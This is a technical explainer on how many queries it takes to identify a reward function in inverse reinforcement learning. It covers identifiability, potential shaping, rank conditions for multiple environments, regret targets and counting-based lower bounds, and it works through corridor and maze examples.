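# How many queries it takes to identify a reward function when environments can be chosen

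## Rewards, environments and what a query bound counts

A reward function assigns a number to each situation an agent can be in, with higher numbers for situations that somebody wants more. Engineers use reward functions to set goals for robots and software agents. Writing a good one by hand is difficult, so researchers often try to infer it from what a person does or prefers. But behaviour in one setting usually fits many reward functions. Researchers can rule out most of these by watching the same person in other settings, especially settings chosen for the purpose. Over the past ten years, people have proved a fair number of theorems about how many observations this takes.

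### Markov decision processes

A Markov decision process, the standard model of an agent acting over time, consists of a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities (the chance of landing in each next state, given the present state and action), a distribution over starting states, and a reward for each state. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The *environment* is everything in this model except the reward, plus a rule for how much future rewards count.

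Suppose a robot is in a corridor of three rooms, in this order: hall, kitchen, workshop. It can either stay put or move to the next room, and in the workshop both actions leave it where it is. Every move succeeds, so all the transition probabilities are 0 or 1. The robot starts in the hall, and the rewards are 0 for the hall, 0.5 for the kitchen and 1 for the workshop.

A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for every state, such as "always move on". The *value* of a policy is the reward an agent following it can expect to collect over time. Rewards can be counted for a fixed number of steps, called the *horizon*, or forever, in which case each step's weight is the previous step's weight times a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1, so that later rewards matter less. In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) use the discounted version, count rewards on arrival,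 and multiply everything by 1 − γ so that the weights sum to 1. With γ = 0.9, the first room the robot enters gets weight 0.1, the second 0.09, and the third 0.081.

Adding up the weights of the steps spent in each state gives the policy's *state occupancy*. A robot that always moves on is in the kitchen for one step and in the workshop ever after, so its occupancy is (0, 0.1, 0.9). A robot that stops in the kitchen has occupancy (0, 1, 0). Value is then the dot product of reward and occupancy:

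$$V = r^\top \eta = 0 \cdot 0 + 0.5 \cdot 0.1 + 1 \cdot 0.9 = 0.95,$$

against 0.5 for stopping in the kitchen. The environment and the policy fix the occupancy η, and the reward enters only through this product. So whenever a person's behaviour shows that one policy is at least as good as another, the learner gains a linear inequality, $r^\top(\eta_1 - \eta_2) \ge 0$, on the unknown rewards. Most of the geometry in this subject comes from that one fact.

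### Inverse reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning looks for a good policy given a reward. Inverse reinforcement learning, introduced in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000), looks for the reward behind observed optimal behaviour, using data that contain states and actions but no rewards. Economists call this problem dynamic discrete choice, and *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) proves that a common version of their model predicts exactly the same behaviour as a common version of the machine learning model.

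Ng and Russell called the central difficulty *degeneracy*, meaning that a large set of rewards makes the same policy optimal. Suppose an observer of the corridor knows only that "always move on" is optimal. Leaving the kitchen must then be at least as good as staying, so $r_{\text{workshop}} \ge r_{\text{kitchen}}$, and the same is true of the hall, so $0.1\,r_{\text{kitchen}} + 0.9\,r_{\text{workshop}} \ge r_{\text{hall}}$. The observer can infer nothing else about the rewards. The true rewards (0, 0.5, 1) satisfy both inequalities, but so do (0.8, 0.1, 1) and a reward of zero everywhere, which makes all policies equally good.

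The same holds in general. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate Ng and Russell's theorem that a policy π is optimal for a reward vector R exactly when

$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R \ge 0 \quad \text{for every action } a.$$

Here $P_\pi$ is the matrix of transition probabilities under the policy, $P_a$ is the matrix for an agent that always takes action $a$, and the inverse turns one-step rewards into long-run values. For the corridor, this formula gives the two inequalities above. A learner begins with a *reward class*, the set of rewards it considers possible before making any queries. The rewards in this class that satisfy all the inequalities so far make up the *feasible set*.

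More data from the same environment may not shrink that set. Amin and Singh draw a small grid maze with two marked squares, x and y, in which the demonstrator takes a shortest route to x from every square and stays there. The only reward may be at x, or there may also be a smaller reward at y, which the demonstrator collects whenever a shortest route to x passes through it. Both reward functions produce the same behavior, so more demonstrations in this maze cannot distinguish them.

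Moving the walls can give a lower bound on $r_y/r_x$ that no amount of observation in the original maze could provide. In one altered maze, the demonstrator stops at y instead of walking to x wherever x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4. With γ = 0.9 and no reward elsewhere, stopping at y is worth $0.9^3 r_y$ and walking to x is worth $0.9^{10} r_x$, so $r_y$ must be at least $0.9^7 \approx 0.48$ times $r_x$. In the original maze, the demonstrator walked away from y towards x, so the ratio is also below 1.

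Some reward functions differ in ways that no choice of environment can reveal. For instance, adding the same constant to all rewards never alters behaviour. Rewards that lead to the same optimal behaviour in every environment under consideration form an *equivalence class*. *Identification* means reducing the feasible set to one such class, or to within a small distance of it.

Leftover ambiguity about the reward matters because a system can learn a reward that fits its training environments and then pursue something other than the intended goal in a new one, a failure known as goal misgeneralization. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, illustrate it with a mouse in mazes where the cheese is usually in the top-left corner, so that "go to the corner" and "go to the cheese" call for different behaviour only in the few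 mazes where the cheese is elsewhere. A lemma in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) covers the extreme case, in which two goals have the same optimal policies in every training environment but diverge sharply elsewhere. Training on the intended goal may then produce a capable agent that performs very badly on that goal in a new environment.

### How to read a bound

A query is one request to the demonstrator, and *query complexity* is the number of requests it takes to reach a stated accuracy. *Sample complexity* is the corresponding number of random observations, such as trajectories or single transitions. Epsilon (ε) is the error tolerated, and delta (δ) is the allowed probability that the guarantee fails. Yinglun Zhu (2023), in *Interactive Machine Learning*, gives the usual form for classifiers: with probability at least 1 − δ, the learner must find one whose error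 exceeds the best available by at most ε. At δ = 0.05, one run in twenty may miss this target. If the demonstrator never errs and nothing else is random, δ is not needed.

An upper bound is a number of queries that is enough for some method to succeed, and a lower bound is a number below which no method can succeed. Setting a query budget requires both, because the upper bound may be more queries than necessary and the lower bound may be too few for any method.

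The number of queries also depends on who picks them. A passive learner takes whatever examples come. An active learner picks its own queries based on earlier answers. In taught learning, a teacher who already knows the answer picks the examples.

*An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) compares passive learning, active learning and teaching on the toy problem of finding an unknown threshold between 0 and 1 from points labelled by whether they lie below it. For an error of 0.001, a passive learner needs on the order of 1,000 random points, because the gaps between n random points average about 1/n. An active learner needs about 10, because each query halves the interval. A teacher needs 2 points for any accuracy, one just below the threshold and one just above.

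*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies a teacher who knows the reward and first selects informative environments, then selects the feedback to give in them. When answers are free of error, any set of queries that lets an active learner identify the reward would also work for a teacher, so the teacher's minimum is never higher than the learner's and is often far lower. A teaching bound can therefore greatly underestimate how many queries a lab needs if it does not yet know the reward.

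Most theorems use big-O notation. A count is O(log(1/ε)) if it never exceeds C·log(1/ε) for some constant C, and Ω(log(1/ε)) if it never falls below some positive constant multiple of log(1/ε). A tilde over the O means that the expression also leaves out logarithmic factors. The notation describes how a count grows, which is useful for comparing methods but not enough to determine how many queries to plan for. At ε = 0.01, log₂(1/ε) is about 6.6, so the bound is about 7 queries if C is 1 and about 6,600 if C is 1,000.

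Worst-case and average figures can differ too. A learner that searches for the threshold by moving along the interval in steps of 0.001 asks about 500 questions on average and about 1,000 if the threshold is at the far end. Binary search asks about 10 in both cases.

### What one query returns

The meaning of a query bound depends on what the demonstrator provides in response to one query, which varies widely across published work. Amin and Singh, like Amin and colleagues, mostly assume that the demonstrator supplies a full policy, which gives an action for every state, including states that a single run would never visit. Other methods ask for a trajectory, which is one run from start to finish, or for one action at one state. In work that *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reviews, a person only says which of two trajectories is better.

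For example, in a 10 × 10 maze with five actions (four directions and staying put), one action carries at most $\log_2 5 \approx 2.3$ bits, where a bit is the most that a yes/no answer can convey.

| Answer to one query | What the learner receives | Most it can convey |
|---|---|---|
| Full policy | an action for each of 100 squares | 232 bits |
| Trajectory of 20 steps | an action at each step | 46 bits |
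| Action label | one action at one square | 2.3 bits |
| Comparison | the better of two trajectories | 1 bit |

These are ceilings. An action that the learner could already predict conveys nothing, and in most mazes most actions are predictable. Still, "ten queries" can mean up to 2,320 bits or up to 10. Amin and colleagues prove a bound for chosen tasks that does not grow with the number of states at all, and it depends on getting an answer about every state at once. (A *task*, in their sense, is an environment plus a known reward that comes on top of the unknown one. For a self-driving car, the unknown part might be courtesy to pedestrians and the known part a bonus for completing a parallel park.)

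*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats all the different answers as choices from a set of options. For a comparison, the set contains two options; for a demonstration, it contains every possible trajectory. If the person always chooses the best option, a comparison restricts the feasible set by one linear inequality, while a demonstration restricts it by one inequality for every trajectory the person did not choose.

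Larian and colleagues compared types of feedback in a small environment. Demonstrations left the smallest feasible region after five queries of each type, but comparisons did when feedback was unlimited, because they can rank trajectories that no optimal demonstrator would produce. So demonstrations are more informative per query when only a few queries are allowed, but not in general.

People also make mistakes, which Jeon and colleagues model by having the probability of choosing an option rise exponentially with its reward. This noise reduces the information in each answer. If a person picks the better of two trajectories only 75% of the time, a comparison conveys at most 0.19 bits, a fifth of the ceiling in the table. According to *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, all earlier sample-complexity theory for inverse reinforcement learning assumed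 a perfectly rational expert, for whom one observation in each state is enough to determine the policy.

Newer work drops that assumption and so needs repeated demonstrations. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026), the learner picks an environment in each of n rounds and receives a batch of m trajectories from a demonstrator whose actions are partly random. Fifty rounds with batches of 20 come to 1,000 demonstrations, so counting rounds as demonstrations understates the total by a factor of 20.

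### A running case

Suppose a robotics lab wants to recover a reward with 1,000 unknown parameters, each between −1 and 1, to an accuracy of 0.01. It has 10,000 environments available, which share their states and actions but differ in where objects start and how they move. Villin and colleagues have a similar situation in mind, where changing an object's mass or friction is easy but every demonstration takes a skilled operator. If a demonstration lasts five minutes, one demonstration in each environment takes about 833 hours of operator time. An accuracy of 0.01 divides each parameter's range into 100 distinguishable values, so the reward class contains about $100^{1000} = 10^{2000}$ distinguishable rewards.

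"Accuracy 0.01" is ambiguous until the measure of error is specified. It can mean that every parameter is within 0.01 of its true value, ignoring differences that never affect behaviour. It can also refer to *regret*, the value lost under the true reward by acting on the estimated one. Villin and colleagues use a version of regret and take the worst case over the available environments.

If each parameter is the reward of one state, a policy's value is the dot product of its occupancies and the parameters. Occupancies sum to 1, so if each state's reward is off by at most 0.01, the lab will misjudge any policy's value by at most 0.01. The policy that looks best can then be worse than the best policy by at most 0.02, since the lab may overrate the first by 0.01 and underrate the second by 0.01. If the parameters are instead weights on 1,000 features that can all be active at once, the errors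 can add up to 10 in a single state, so a bound of 0.01 per parameter guarantees very little.

An estimate can have low regret without being close to the true parameters. In the corridor, an estimate of (0.8, 0.1, 1) is far from the true (0, 0.5, 1) but has zero regret, because both lead the robot to the workshop. A lab that only cares about performance in its own 10,000 environments may therefore need far fewer queries than one that wants to know the parameters.

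## Which differences between rewards must be resolved

Before setting a query budget, a lab has to decide which differences between candidate rewards to resolve. Amin and Singh distinguish two kinds of ambiguity: *representational unidentifiability*, which no experiment can remove, and *experimental unidentifiability*, which another environment can remove.

The maze with the marked squares x and y has both experimental and representational ambiguity. Whether the demonstrator also values y is an experimental ambiguity, because moving the walls settles it. The scale of the rewards and any constant added to them are representational ambiguities, because the demonstrator's walks only show how squares compare with each other. Wherever the walls are, rewards of 10 at x and 6 at y lead to the same walks as rewards of 1 and 0.6, and adding 5 to the reward of every square doesn't change the walks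 either.

### Scale and shift

Amin and Singh call rewards in the same equivalence class *behaviourally equivalent*. Their definition covers every environment with the given states, whatever its actions, transition probabilities and discount factor. They prove that R and R′ are equivalent exactly when R′ = αR + c for some α > 0 and some constant c.

For one direction, each policy's occupancies sum to 1, so adding c to every state's reward adds c to every policy's value. Multiplying the rewards by a positive α multiplies every value by α. Neither change affects which policy is best.

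For the other direction, we can shift and scale each reward so that its lowest state gets 0 and its highest gets 1. For example, (1, 2, 3, 4) becomes (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1). Suppose two rewards agree on the best and worst states, but the first gives some state 0.5 and the second gives it 0.6. An experimenter can then offer a choice between staying in that state forever and a gamble that leads to the best state with probability 0.55 and to the worst state otherwise. A demonstrator with the first reward gambles, and one with the second stays. If the rewards disagree about which states are best or worst, a direct choice between two states is enough to distinguish them.

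Amin and Singh require an algorithm to succeed only when the true reward is not constant. A constant reward, like the all-zero reward in the corridor, fits any behaviour, however many environments are used. An algorithm guaranteed to recognise an indifferent demonstrator would therefore sometimes be wrong about one who has preferences.

In the running example of 1,000 state rewards, fixing the lowest and highest values leaves 998 numbers to find, which hardly changes the query budget. It has more effect on the meaning of "accuracy 0.01", which on the stretched scale is a hundredth of the gap between the best and worst states. If the true rewards range from 0.4 to 0.6, that is 0.002 in the original units.

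### Known task rewards fix the scale

Amin and colleagues allow rewards to differ only by a constant shift. In their tasks the demonstrator maximises θ + R, the unknown reward plus the known one, so the demonstrator's choices can reveal the scale of θ. Suppose θ is 0.5 in the kitchen and 1 in the workshop. The demonstrator prefers the workshop, and would still prefer it if θ were twice as large. If the lab adds a bonus of 0.7 in the kitchen, the demonstrator prefers the kitchen, by 1.2 to 1. With θ doubled, the demonstrator would still prefer the workshop, by 2 to 1.7.

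Their Proposition 1 makes this exact: θ and θ′ have the same optimal policies in every task if and only if they differ by a constant. The proof takes a few lines:

1. If θ − θ′ equals c in every state, every policy's value shifts by c, as above, so the optimal policies are the same.
2. If θ − θ′ is not constant, choose the task reward R = −θ′. Under θ′ + R all rewards are zero and every policy is optimal.
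3. Under θ + R = θ − θ′, some state i is worth less than some state j. Let the demonstrator choose in i between staying there and moving to j, and make j impossible to leave. Staying in i is now suboptimal under θ but still optimal under θ′, so the sets of optimal policies differ.

This argument compares whole sets of optimal policies, but a lab usually sees only one policy. In step 3, a demonstrator with reward θ′ is indifferent, so it might move to j anyway. Choosing R = −(θ + θ′)/2 removes this problem because the combined rewards are then (θ − θ′)/2 and its negative. The two candidates therefore rank i and j in opposite orders, and one demonstration is enough to distinguish them.

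A lab needs to know the scale of the learned reward if engineers will later add a known penalty for battery use or a bonus for finishing a job. Without the scale, they cannot tell how much battery use to accept for a given gain in courtesy. The scale is irrelevant if the robot will only ever maximise the learned reward.

### Potential shaping

So far rewards have depended only on the state. If they can also depend on the action, a new kind of ambiguity appears that is much larger than a scale and a shift.

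Suppose a robot moves between a kitchen and a workshop, with a discount factor of 0.5. In either room it can stay or switch, and every move succeeds. We can take any reward function and subtract 0.5 from the reward for switching from the kitchen to the workshop, add 0.5 to the reward for staying in the workshop, and add 1 to the reward for leaving it. These changes don't affect the robot's choices. Being in the workshop is now worth exactly 1 more than before, whatever the robot does next, and being in the kitchen is worth the same as before. Entering the workshop gives 0.5 less reward immediately, but the workshop's extra value of 1 comes a step later and is discounted to 0.5, which cancels the loss.

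This is an example of *potential shaping*. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that adding γΥ(s′) − Υ(s) to the reward for each move from s to s′ leaves the optimal policies unchanged, for any function Υ of the state. Along any trajectory the added terms cancel in pairs, leaving only −Υ of the starting state, which the agent cannot affect. In the two rooms, Υ is 0 for the kitchen and −1 for the workshop.

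Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, work out how much ambiguity remains when the demonstrator is noisy in a particular way. Their demonstrator is *entropy-regularised*: it maximises reward plus λ times the randomness (entropy) of its own choices. Such a demonstrator takes every action sometimes and better actions more often:

$$\pi(a\mid s) = \exp\!\left(\frac{Q(s,a)-v(s)}{\lambda}\right), \qquad Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s').$$

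Here T gives the transition probabilities, v(s) is the long-run value of being in state s (including the entropy term), and Q(s,a) is the long-run value of taking action a there. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(s,a) = \lambda\log\pi(a\mid s) + v(s) - \gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s').$$

Cao and colleagues prove that *every* choice of v in this formula yields a reward that produces exactly the observed policy, so one number per state remains undetermined. For example, with 1,000 states and 4 actions, the reward has 4,000 entries, but the policy has only 3,000 independent numbers because the probabilities in each state sum to 1. This leaves 1,000 undetermined numbers, one for each state.

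A demonstrator's errors are useful when their rate depends on the stakes, because the learner can then infer how much better one action is than another. This gives the learner an equation, whereas an errorless demonstrator gives only an inequality, because it shows which action is better but not by how much. The error rates also fix the scale of the reward without any task rewards, but only if the lab knows λ, because doubling both λ and all the rewards leaves the policy unchanged.

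### Two environments and the rank condition

Suppose a second environment has a slippery floor, so that an attempt to switch rooms succeeds only half the time. Under the altered reward, the robot still loses 0.5 on every attempt to enter the workshop but gets there on only half of them. The original and altered rewards now predict different behaviour, which removes the ambiguity.

Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn this into a test that a lab can run. Suppose the lab knows the demonstrator's exact policies π₁ and π₂ in two environments with the same reward. The formula for r holds in both, so the two expressions must be equal. For each action a this gives

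$$(I-\gamma_1T^1_a)\,v_1-(I-\gamma_2T^2_a)\,v_2=\lambda\big(\log\pi_2(a\mid\cdot)-\log\pi_1(a\mid\cdot)\big),$$

where $T^1_a$ and $T^2_a$ are the transition matrices for action a in the two environments. The right side is known. The unknowns are the two value functions, with 2|S| entries in total for |S| states, and stacking the equations for all actions gives |A||S| equations.

The lab can never determine the reward's additive constant, because adding a constant to the reward adds a constant to v₁ and another to v₂, and the equations still hold. The stacked matrix can therefore have rank at most 2|S| − 1. Rolland and colleagues prove that the lab can recover the reward up to a constant if and only if the matrix reaches this rank.

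For the two rooms, with a dry floor in one environment and a slippery floor in the other, the matrix is

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0&-0.5&0\\0&0.5&0&-0.5\\1&-0.5&-0.75&0.25\\-0.5&1&0.25&-0.75\end{pmatrix}.$$

The top two rows belong to "stay" and the bottom two to "switch". We can find the rank from the vectors that the matrix sends to zero. For these vectors, the top rows give v₁ = v₂. The third row then becomes 0.25 times the difference between the kitchen's value and the workshop's, so the two values must be equal. Only constant vectors are left, so the rank is 3 = 2·2 − 1 and two environments are enough.

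Cao and colleagues had already stated an equivalent condition, calling a pair of environments *value-distinguishing* if only constant functions solve the system with zeros on the right side. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) interprets this condition in terms of shaping. Under this interpretation, the lab fails exactly when it could shape the reward with one potential in the first environment and another in the second and get the same non-trivially altered reward in both.

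The rank form is easier to check and requires only the transition probabilities and discount factors, not demonstrations. In the running case, a lab with good simulators could test any of its 49,995,000 pairs of environments before an operator touches a robot. For 1,000 states, the test requires a rank of 1,999.

Many pairs of environments will probably pass the rank test. Rolland and colleagues drew random transition matrices with 18 states and 5 actions, and the rank was the required 35 for all 100 random seeds. A grid of 100 squares also passed when moves went astray with probability 0.4 in one environment and 0.2 in the other.

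Changing only the discount factor can be enough too. This works if and only if the differences between the actions' transition matrices, stacked vertically, have rank |S| − 1. Rolland and colleagues give an example with three states and two actions where it fails. From each state, both actions lead to the third state with the same probability, so they differ only in how they split the remaining probability between the other two. The stacked differences have rank 1 instead of 2, and the full matrix has rank 4 instead of 5. They report that with a third discount factor, the corresponding matrix for three environments has rank 8, which is enough because the required rank is 3·3 − 1.

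These results assume that the reward depends only on the state and action. If it can also depend on the next state, changing the transition probabilities cannot reveal potential shaping. In the two rooms, suppose the robot loses the 0.5 only when it arrives in the workshop. Then the loss and the later gain always come together, on any floor. Changing the discount factor still helps, because the shaping terms cancel only at the discount factor they were designed for.

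Rewards that depend only on the state are easier to identify. Rolland and colleagues note that the condition for two discount factors is also the condition for recovering such a reward from a single environment. So if the lab's 1,000 parameters are state rewards, and the demonstrator is noisy in this way with a known λ, one well-chosen environment may be enough to identify them.

A deadline, or finite horizon, can have a similar effect because the lab sees the same state with different amounts of time left. Cao and colleagues, extending work by Kim and colleagues, show that this can identify a reward that does not change over time. Any horizon of at least d + 1 steps is enough if moves always succeed and the robot can stay put in its starting state and reach every other state within d moves. Without the option of staying put, the reward may not be identifiable. In a maze where every move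 goes between a black square and a white one, as on a chessboard, adding c to the reward of every black square and subtracting c/γ from that of every white one does not change behaviour.

### What exact policies leave out

The theorems assume exact action probabilities, which a lab has to estimate by counting actions in demonstrations, so "two environments" does not specify how many demonstrations are needed. Rare actions are the main difficulty because the formula uses the logarithm of the probability. If the demonstrator takes an action once in 1,000 visits to a state, estimating that logarithm with a standard error of 0.1 takes about 100,000 visits.

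Errors can also grow when the lab solves the equations. Cao and colleagues point out that the stability of the answer depends on the system's conditioning, meaning how far the matrix is from losing rank. Suppose switching succeeds 99% of the time on the slippery floor instead of 50%. The rank is still 3, but the coefficient of 0.25 above drops to 0.005. With λ = 1, an error of 0.01 in the measured log-probabilities can then shift the estimated difference between the rooms' values by 2, compared with 0.04 before. A lab should therefore consider conditioning as well as the rank test when choosing pairs of environments.

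The transition probabilities may be estimates as well, and a tiny perturbation can make a failing matrix pass the test. Rolland and colleagues show that if every estimated transition matrix is within ε of the true one (in spectral norm), the true environments pass whenever the second-smallest singular value of the test matrix built from the estimates exceeds $\varepsilon\sqrt{2|A|}\max(\gamma_1,\gamma_2)$. With four actions and a discount factor of 0.9, this threshold is about 2.5ε.

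Getting ε that small may take a lot of data. For 1,000 states, 4 actions, ε = 0.01 and a 5% chance of failure, their sampling bound is about 56 billion transitions per action in each environment. This is an upper bound and probably a loose one, and the transitions can come from a simulator instead of an operator. It still suggests that assuming known dynamics is a substantial assumption for a physical robot.

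*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) proves that when rewards are linear in known features and are learned from demonstrations, the squared error of the estimated parameters falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of trajectories. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many trajectories. The error measure weights each direction in parameter space by how much it affects the demonstrator's behaviour. A direction with no effect gets zero weight, so the bound gives no guarantee about it however large n is.

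### Rewards that the available environments cannot reveal

Some ambiguity remains with any number of environments and any amount of data. Rolland and colleagues call a variable *exogenous* if its next value depends only on its present value, and not on the agent's actions or anything else in the state. Weather is an example, because the robot cannot affect it, even though it can affect everything the robot does.

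Suppose someone adds a bonus of 5 to every state in which it is raining. Policies don't affect the weather, so every policy gains the same total bonus and the best policy stays the best. Testing more environments with different climates doesn't change this. If the weather has k possible values, the lab can never determine k constants, one for each kind of weather. Rolland and colleagues conclude that no number of demonstrators can identify the reward.

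The result does not contradict Amin and Singh, whose experimenter can choose any transition probabilities, including ones under which the robot's actions cause rain. It applies when the agent cannot control the variable in any *available* environment, which must be common in practice. For example, a lab that can change only friction and starting positions cannot find out how much its operators value daylight, because the robot cannot affect daylight in any of the lab's environments.

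Rolland and colleagues test this on a standard model of a firm deciding how much to invest. The state is the firm's capital and productivity, with 20 levels of each, and productivity is exogenous. Two environments with different volatility give a rank of 552, but identification needs 799. The exogenous variable accounts for only 20 of the 248 dimensions that remain free. The other 228 must remain because the two environments are too similar, and more varied environments might remove them.

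Another remedy is to restrict the reward class. If the reward in the investment model must be a weighted sum of three known features (sales, existing capital and new investment), the corresponding matrix has full rank and the two environments determine all three weights exactly. This also removes the ambiguity of adding a constant to the reward, because no weighted sum of these features equals the same nonzero value in every state.

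Varied environments are still needed when the features are known. Larian and colleagues prove a *single-environment ambiguity theorem* for rewards of the form w·φ, where φ lists the features and w their unknown weights. In each environment, the differences in total discounted features between pairs of possible trajectories span a space. If the second environment's space contains a direction that the first's lacks, then some wrong w is consistent with every answer obtainable in the first environment but conflicts with an answer from the second.

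The proof uses a direction u that is perpendicular to all the differences in the first environment but not to all those in the second. Adding a multiple of u to the true weights leaves every comparison between trajectories in the first environment unchanged. A large enough multiple, with the right sign, reverses a comparison in the second. For instance, if nothing in the first environment can break, u can be the direction that changes only the weight on broken objects.

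The theorem covers any number of demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and emergency stops. Noisy answers would not help either, because the differences in value are identical, not just their order. But the theorem does not apply when one environment already spans every relevant direction, so it is consistent with the cases above in which a single environment is enough.

### Identifying the reward or achieving low regret

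A lab can avoid much of this difficulty by aiming only for low regret on a stated set of environments. Rolland and colleagues give an exact test for when this works. Suppose the lab has observed the demonstrator in environments 1 and 2 and wants a robot to act well in environment 3. Any reward that fits the observations leads to the optimal (entropy-regularised) policy there if and only if

$$\operatorname{rank}(A_{12}) = \operatorname{rank}(A_{123}) - |S|,$$

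where $A_{12}$ is the matrix for the two observed environments and $A_{123}$ is the larger matrix that includes the third. Environment 3 adds |S| unknowns, namely its own values. If it adds only |S| independent equations as well, these go entirely into determining the new values and nothing is left over to constrain the reward. A demonstration there would teach the lab nothing new. If the rank rises by more than |S|, some reward that fits both observed environments gives a suboptimal policy in the third.

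This condition is often much easier to meet than identification. In the investment model, the two environments with volatilities of 0.02 and 0.04 leave 248 dimensions free, yet are enough to predict the firm's behaviour at a volatility of 0.6. In a grid of 400 states where an exogenous wind pushes the agent, demonstrations under four different wind distributions do not identify the reward, but are enough to train an optimal agent for any other wind distribution. Further demonstrators add nothing, and Rolland and colleagues conjecture that the number of distributions is linked to the number of directions in which the wind can blow, which is also four.

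A regret target must also specify how to combine regret across environments. Larian and colleagues average it over the evaluation set, while Villin and colleagues take the worst case. With 10,000 environments, an average regret of 0.01 can mean a regret of 1 in each of 100 environments and 0 in the rest. The average is the wrong target if those 100 are the environments with people in the room.

The main risk of aiming for low regret is that the set of environments may change. The constants attached to the weather are harmless as long as no robot can affect the weather. But if a lab learns a reward in buildings where the robot cannot touch the lights, and later connects the robot to the light switches, the robot can now choose whether the lights are on, and the demonstrations contain no information about how much anyone wants them on. A lab that can list its environments and expects the list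 to stay fixed can save queries by targeting regret. A lab that expects to add abilities or kinds of environment should try to identify the reward, or at least use the rank test on each addition before relying on the old estimate.

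## The minimum set by the number of candidate rewards

Once a lab has decided which rewards count as different, it can work out by counting alone a number of queries below which no method succeeds.

### Counting the possible answers

Suppose N candidate rewards remain, no two of them equivalent, and every query has K possible answers, all free of error. After n queries, a learner has seen one of at most $K^n$ sequences of answers. Choosing each query in light of earlier answers turns these sequences into a tree with K branches at every fork, but the tree still has at most $K^n$ ends. If N is larger than $K^n$, two candidates share an end and the learner will be wrong about one of them. So the learner needs

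$$n \ge \frac{\log N}{\log K}.$$

Identifying one reward function among a million candidates takes at least 20 yes/no answers, since 19 answers can distinguish only 524,288. Letting the learner fail 5% of the time doesn't lower this minimum, because with 19 answers it can correctly identify at most about 52% of the candidates.

In the running case of 1,000 parameters and an accuracy of 0.01, N is about $10^{2000}$. If the robot has 1,000 states and five actions, the minimums are:

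| Answer to one query | Minimum for a million candidates | Minimum for the running case |
|---|---|---|
| Full policy | 1 | 3 |
| Trajectory of 20 steps | 1 | 144 |
| Action label | 9 | 2,862 |
| Comparison | 20 | 6,644 |

A learner can get close to these minimums only if the possible answers to each query are about equally likely. That is plausible for comparisons but not for full policies, so the 3 in the first row is far below the number of queries a learner would realistically need.

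Errors raise the minimum. If each yes/no answer is wrong with probability p, it conveys at most

$$C = 1 + p\log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits, which is the *channel capacity* of information theory. At p = 0.2 this is 0.28 bits, so a million candidates need about 19.9/0.28 ≈ 72 answers, or 68 if the learner may fail 5% of the time. The running case needs about 23,900 comparisons instead of 6,644.

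When there are few candidates, capacity alone understates how many answers a lab needs to be confident. With two candidates, the capacity formula gives four answers. But a majority vote of five answers is wrong 5.8% of the time, so a lab that wants at most a 5% chance of error needs seven. This is why bounds for noisy answers usually contain a log(1/δ) term, where δ is the allowed chance of error, as well as log N.

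### Continuous rewards and rewards written as programs

A continuous reward class contains infinitely many rewards, but a learner that tolerates some error doesn't have to distinguish them all. The *covering number* of the class at accuracy ε therefore replaces N, the number of candidate rewards. It is the smallest number of rewards such that every reward in the class is within ε of at least one of them.

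For d parameters between −1 and 1, with an error of at most ε in each, the calculation is simple. One estimate is close enough for the rewards in a cube of side 2ε, and the whole class is a cube of side 2. After n yes/no answers, the learner can produce at most $2^n$ different estimates, and their cubes have to fill the class. So $2^n (2\epsilon)^d \ge 2^d$, which gives

$$n \ge d\log_2(1/\epsilon).$$

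With d = 1,000 and ε = 0.01, this gives the 6,644 answers in the table. Halving ε requires another 1,000 answers, while doubling the number of parameters requires another 6,644.

Restricting the reward class can lower the minimum much more. Suppose the lab knows that only 20 of the 1,000 parameters differ from zero, but not which ones. Specifying the 20 positions takes 138 bits and their values another 133, so the minimum falls from 6,644 yes/no answers to 271.

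A regret target can also lower the counting minimum. The lab then counts policies instead of rewards, using the shortest list that includes, for every candidate reward, a policy with regret at most ε. Each policy specifies what to do in every environment. If ten policies are enough for all $10^{2000}$ rewards, the counting minimum is only 4 yes/no answers.

The same reasoning applies to rewards written as computer programs. There are $2^L$ programs of L bits, so if they all compute different rewards, a learner needs at least L yes/no answers. In practice many programs compute the same reward or crash, so log₂ N is smaller than L. The 1,000 parameters of the running case take up about 830 bytes. If the lab believes that a 200-byte program computes the reward, at most 1,600 bits are unknown, however many states the program applies to.

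### Informative priors

All these figures are for the worst case. If some candidates are more likely than others, the learner can do better on average. The entropy of the prior,

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i,$$

then replaces log₂ N, and the two are equal when all candidates are equally likely. No strategy averages fewer than H yes/no questions, and a learner free to ask any yes/no question can average fewer than H + 1.

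Suppose one of a million candidates has probability 0.9 and the rest share the remaining 0.1 equally. The entropy is about 2.5 bits. A learner that first asks whether the favourite is correct needs one question 90% of the time and at most 21 otherwise, so it needs about 3 on average. The worst case rises from 20 questions to 21.

A learner that plans its questions around a confident but wrong prior needs many of them. Identifying a reward with prior probability p takes about log₂(1/p) questions, so if the prior gave the true reward one chance in a trillion, the learner needs about 40.

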